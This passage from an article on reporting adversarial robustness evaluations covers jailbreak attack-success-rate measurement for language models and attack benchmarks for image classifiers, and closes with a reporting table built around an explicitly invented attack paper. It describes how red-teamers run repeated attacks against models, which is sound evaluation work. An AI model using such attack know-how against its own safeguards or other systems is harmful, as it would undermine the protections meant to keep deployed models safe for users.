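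The benchmark also grades each model by dividing its violation rate by that of a reference model. A ratio of at most 0.5 is graded "Very Good", below 1.5 "Good", below 3 "Fair" and anything higher "Poor". "Excellent" requires a violation rate of 0.1% or less. The division is meant to correct for errors that affect every model, but it does not remove the effect of false alarms. In the earlier example, a model with a true violation rate of 10% should be graded "Poor", because its rate is five times the reference model's 2%. The judge's figures of 18% and 11.6% give a ratio of 1.55, so the model is graded "Fair".

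MLCommons withholds each model's results by hazard until it can publish them with margins of error that include the judge's error. This is sensible, and the same caution should apply to small differences between overall scores.

### What to report

Reports should include cost because attempts are cheap enough to repeat many times. Anthropic announced a price for Fable 5.2 of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At that price, an attempt with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 2.8 cents. One attempt on each of 100 prompts costs $2.80, and 392 attempts on each cost about $1,100, excluding the cost of the judge and any model that writes the attacks.

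The stopping rule can also change the ASR per attempt. Suppose one prompt always succeeds, another never does, and each may have up to 100 attempts. If the attacker stops trying a prompt once it succeeds, there is one success in 101 attempts, a rate of about 1%. Without early stopping, there are 100 successes in 200 attempts, or 50%. The attacker breaks 50% of the prompts either way.

A report of an ASR for a language model should state:

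- **Prompt set:** the source, the number of prompts, how the evaluator chose them, the policy they are meant to violate and the success rate of the plain prompts. If the prompts are secret, the report should say who can inspect them.
- **Attempts:** the number per prompt, whether the attacker learns from failures, and the ASR at several counts, with prompts or scenarios as the sample size.
- **Stopping rule:** when an attack ends, and which program picks the reply that the judge sees.
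- **Sampling settings:** temperature, other settings that affect randomness, the maximum reply length and whether extended thinking was on.
- **System version:** the exact model, the date, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and every safeguard around the model.
- **Judge:** its version and instructions, the definition of success, and its TPR and FPR against human labels, separately for each system and attack and for plain prompts.
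- **Token cost:** tokens read and written by the target, the attacker and the judge, including failed attempts and tuning.

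## Checklists, benchmark rules and a complete report

Researchers, conferences and standards bodies have written rules relevant to robustness evaluations. Each set covers only part of what a full report needs, and few of the rules are binding.

### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues sort the items of their checklist into three tiers:

| Tier | What it covers | Examples of flaws or tests |
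|---|---|---|
| Common severe flaws | Errors that can invalidate any claim of robustness | No precise threat model, no adaptive attack, no clean accuracy, no code or trained weights |
| Common pitfalls | Errors that matter for many defenses but not all | No gradient-free attack, too few iterations, a comparison with a defense that others have already broken |
| Special-case pitfalls | Tests that help with a smaller share of defenses | Trying to prove robustness, attacking with random noise, trying a new attack on defenses known to be weak |

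The first item on the list is an instruction not to follow the list mindlessly. Carlini and colleagues call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They think a completely ineffective defense could probably satisfy all of them, and they point out that some of the strongest defenses, including the one by Mądry and colleagues, do not. They included each item because it would have revealed the flaw in several broken evaluations they knew of.

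The checklist is voluntary. Carlini and colleagues planned to keep updating it because they expected the common flaws to change, but the published version is dated 18 February 2019. That version has no item on attack code that returns the last point instead of the best one, a flaw that Pintor and colleagues described three years later. It also has no items on confidence intervals, running time or tests with people.

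It recommends reporting a short table of different attacks, each tuned to the defense, rather than a long table of nearly identical ones. It also recommends that if a defense originally claimed 99% accuracy and later work reduced that to 80%, new papers should compare their results with the 80%.

### RobustBench's entry conditions

RobustBench, the public leaderboard, has binding rules, but only for teams that want a place on it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, accept only models that meet three restrictions:

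- The model's gradients are generally not zero.
- The model contains no randomness, so it always gives the same answer to the same input.
- The model does not run a search of its own (an optimization loop) before answering.

Defenses that break these restrictions often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and no standard test works reliably on them. Croce and colleagues keep the restrictions so that the test is reliable, and accept that this may bias the leaderboard. They intend to lift the restrictions if reliable standard tests for these defenses appear.

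A team must also publish a paper about its method and share the trained weights, though it can share them privately. The organizers then run AutoAttack themselves at a fixed perturbation budget, such as ℓ∞ 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They can temporarily list a model without its weights, but they mark the result as unverified.

AutoAttack also raises a warning if its gradient-free part, Square Attack, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks achieved. The organizers added this warning after testing the k-winners-take-all defense. The defense's paper had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%. When the organizers gave Square Attack 30 restarts instead of one, it fell to 7.4%.

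The three restrictions were still in force in May 2026, according to the package documentation by Croce and colleagues. The submission form has fields for the accuracy reported in the original paper, the accuracy under AutoAttack, the number of forward passes and any extra training data. Extra data gives a model a clear advantage, so if a comparison doesn't mention it, readers can credit the training method with a gain that came from the data.

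The collection of models is also useful for papers about attacks. When Croce and colleagues wrote, the two best attacks on a much-tested model by Mądry and colleagues differed by only 0.03 points of robust accuracy. A new attack that ranks first on that model alone may be well suited to it without being stronger in general, so Croce and colleagues recommend testing attacks on many models.

### The NeurIPS checklist

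NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, requires every author to complete a general checklist of 16 questions, answering each "Yes", "No" or "N/A" with a short justification. It rejects papers without review if they omit the checklist. Answering "No" is generally not a reason for rejection, so authors can usually meet the requirement by disclosing that they did not follow a practice.

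Several questions bear directly on robustness reports:

| Question | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claims | Whether the abstract matches the results and how far they generalize | The threat model |
| 7. Statistical significance | Error bars, how the authors calculated them and which source of variation they describe | Whether the attack was strong enough |
| 8. Compute | Type of processor, memory, running time, total compute and whether failed experiments used more | Whether other users shared the GPU |
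| 14. Human participants | Full instructions, screenshots and pay | Clean-image baselines and equivalence margins |

A paper can answer "Yes" to question 8 without saying whether its times were measured with exclusive access to the hardware or on a shared machine. This matters for claims about speed because supercomputer benchmarks often run with exclusive access, as von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry*. Such runs show the best speed the machine can reach, but most researchers work on shared machines.

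### Official standards

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is voluntary. The current edition dates from March 2025, and NIST has announced a correction to one page for a future revision. The taxonomy is meant to give later standards and practice guides a common vocabulary, and its section on evaluation takes up less than a page. It is not a reporting standard, but an author can use it to name an attacker's goals and knowledge consistently.

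Vassilev and colleagues also explain why a good test result is not a guarantee, citing theoretical work showing that if a language model has any chance of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt can trigger it. Testing before release can still find many attacks and make the rest harder, but organizations that rely on a model in high-stakes settings may need other protections.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish a series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, is an overview of assessment methods. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. Both parts are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

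The European Union's AI Act is binding law and, as Cinà and colleagues note, introduces robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems. The requirements in Article 15 do not prescribe a particular attack, norm or budget. Cinà and colleagues warn that a certificate based on a weak attack could be invalid, so a company could pass a poor test and still have a vulnerable system.

### Do the rules work?

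Flawed evaluations continued after the 2019 checklist appeared. Pintor and colleagues write that researchers mostly neglected such guidelines because they are hard to apply, and cite the thirteen later defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke. They also cite work showing that evaluators can overestimate robustness even when they follow the guidelines. In 2025, Cinà and colleagues found evaluations with mismatched models, unchecked copies of attack code and unequal computing budgets.

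By 2020, however, nearly all defense papers included an adaptive attack, so many authors had adopted the checklist's central recommendation rather than neglected it, but their attacks were too weak. None of this evidence compares authors who used the checklist with similar authors who did not, so we cannot tell from it how many errors the checklist prevented.

Outside researchers have also rarely volunteered to check defenses. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that one paper re-evaluated defenses for every ten that proposed them. An earlier website, RobustML, collected claims about defenses and relied entirely on other researchers to test them. Croce and colleagues report that these tests were too infrequent to give a full picture.

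RobustBench has been more successful because its organizers run the test themselves. For example, the original paper on a defense by Rice, Wong and Kolter reported 58% robust accuracy, while the leaderboard lists 53.42%. The standard test also lets readers follow progress. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 rose from 66.56% in 2021 to 73.71% in the May 2026 documentation, though these figures are still only upper bounds.

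### The case against checklists

Checklists can encourage box-ticking. An author can tick "adaptive attack" after a half-hearted attempt, and a reviewer may then look less closely. Carlini and colleagues also warn that following their list blindly would probably be counterproductive. Filling in a long checklist also takes time that the author could spend improving the attack.

This objection is strongest for items that require judgement, such as whether the attack was strong enough, because a checklist answer cannot establish that. It is much weaker for factual items. If a paper has to print counts such as "722 of 760", the author cannot leave the denominator vague, and readers need no expertise to notice missing counts. The NeurIPS rule that authors may answer "No" also helps, because it gives them less reason to answer falsely.

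A reporting table should therefore require numbers and settings instead of assurances. Reporting these details does not strengthen a weak attack, but it gives another team the information they need to find the weakness. Automatic tests such as those by Pintor and colleagues can then detect some common errors, and an independent evaluation can detect more.

### The reporting table, with an invented example

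The tables below list the items to report. The right-hand column gives example entries for a paper that compares an attack called QuickStep with PGD and claims "95% success, imperceptible, twice as fast" in its abstract. The paper, QuickStep and all the numbers are **invented**.

**Essential for any comparison**

| Item | What to report | QuickStep (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Model and data | Exact version, safeguards, source and number of inputs | An ordinary ResNet-50 with no defense; 1,000 random pictures from ImageNet's validation set |
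| Attacker | Goal and knowledge | Untargeted, white-box |
| Limit on changes | Norm, ε, pixel scale and where in the pipeline it applies | ℓ∞, 8/255 on a 0–1 scale, before normalization; checked after saving as 8-bit files |
| Definition of success | The rule or, for a language model, the judge and its error rates | The top label is wrong |
| Counts | Successes, inputs attacked and exclusions | 722 of the 760 pictures classified correctly before the attack (95.0%); no exclusions |
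| Accuracy | Clean and robust accuracy on all inputs | 76.0% clean, 3.8% under QuickStep |
| Sampling error | Interval and sample size | 93.2–96.3% (95% Wilson interval, 760 pictures) |
| Attempts | Restarts, seeds or prompts per input, and how their results combine | One run, one seed |
| Settings | Code version and every setting, including defaults | Version 1.0 of the authors' code, cross-entropy loss, 80 iterations, step 2/255, random start, best point kept |
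| Tuning | Settings tried for each attack and the inputs used | 30 settings for QuickStep on 100 other pictures; PGD at its library's defaults |
| Work | Forward and backward passes, or tokens, with failures included | 80 forward and 80 backward passes per picture; no early stopping |
| Baseline | The same details for the older attack, and the inputs on which only one attack succeeds | PGD with 100 iterations: 715 of 760 (94.1%); QuickStep alone succeeds on 19 pictures and PGD alone on 12 (p = 0.28) |

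**Needed to claim that people cannot see the change**

| Item | What to report | QuickStep (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The question, the screen, the viewing time and whether people saw the original | "Is this picture altered?"; own laptops, no time limit, no original |
| Participants | Number recruited and excluded, and their pay | 24 recruited, 4 excluded, £4 for 20 minutes |
| Pictures | Number of each kind, how the authors chose them and ratings per picture | 50 clean and 50 successfully altered; 20 ratings each |
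| Result | Altered compared with clean pictures, with a 90% interval | People called 34% of altered and 12% of clean pictures altered, a gap of 22 points (14–30) |
| Margin | The largest gap that counts as negligible, with a reason and proof of advance choice | None |

**Needed to claim that an attack is faster**

| Item | What to report | QuickStep (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal work | Success rates of both attacks at the same number of passes | No result for PGD at 80 iterations |
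| Hardware | GPU, other users, batch size and precision | One A100 shared with other users, batches of 128, 32-bit |
| Time | What the clock covers, number of runs and GPUs, order and interval | One run each, attack only: 40 seconds for QuickStep, 80 for PGD |

**Needed to claim that a model is more robust**

QuickStep's authors propose no defense, so they can leave this part out.

| Item | What to report |
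|---|---|
| Adaptive attacks | Every attack designed for the defense, including those that failed |
| Checks on the attack | Results with more steps, a larger budget and a gradient-free attack |
| Combined result | The share of inputs that survive every attack |
| Range | Robust accuracy at all budgets, for each norm in the claim |
| Older defenses | The lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found for each |
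| Training | Extra data, model size and forward passes per answer |
| Access | Where others can get the code and trained weights |

**Useful background**

| Item | What to report | QuickStep (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Other distances | Average size under other norms, LPIPS with its version | Mean ℓ2 of 11.0, mean LPIPS of 0.07 (AlexNet version) |
| Convergence | Success rate against iterations | A plot up to 500 iterations |
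| Individual results | A file with the outcome for each input | Published with the code |
| Whole project | Total compute, including failed experiments | About 60 GPU-hours |

### Rewording the abstract

The 95% success rate is correct, but the abstract has to state what it is a percentage of and name the model. The model is an undefended ResNet-50, and PGD at default settings succeeds on it almost as often as QuickStep. The difference is seven images out of 760, or 0.9 percentage points, with a paired 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.4. Because that interval includes zero, the results do not support a claim that QuickStep is the stronger attack.

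The paper should not call its alterations "imperceptible". It may use the word because people accepted 66% of the altered pictures as unaltered, but they accepted 88% of the clean ones. The interval for this 22-point difference goes no lower than 14 points, so the study shows that people could often tell when a picture had been altered.

The claim that QuickStep is "twice as fast" rests on one run of each attack on a shared GPU. QuickStep makes 20% fewer passes, which would reduce 80 seconds to about 64 if time depended only on passes. Other users' jobs or differences in the code could account for the remaining 24 seconds saved. Even the 20% saving may not be an advantage of the method, since PGD might do just as well with 80 iterations. Tuning QuickStep also took 480,000 passes, almost four times as many as the main run.

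An abstract that matches this evidence could read:

> We introduce QuickStep, a white-box attack on image classifiers. On an undefended ResNet-50, it caused errors on 722 of 760 correctly classified ImageNet pictures (95.0%, 95% interval 93.2–96.3%) without changing any pixel value by more than 8/255. PGD at default settings caused errors on 715. QuickStep made 80 forward and 80 backward passes per picture, and PGD made 100 of each. In a study with 20 people, participants judged 34% of the altered pictures and 12% of the clean pictures to be altered.

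The authors could try to support the speed claim by running PGD with 80 iterations, tuning it as carefully as QuickStep and timing both attacks in alternating order on several reserved GPUs. Testing more participants would probably not justify calling the perturbations "imperceptible". The authors would need a less visible attack, perhaps with a budget of 2/255, and would have to measure its success rate again.
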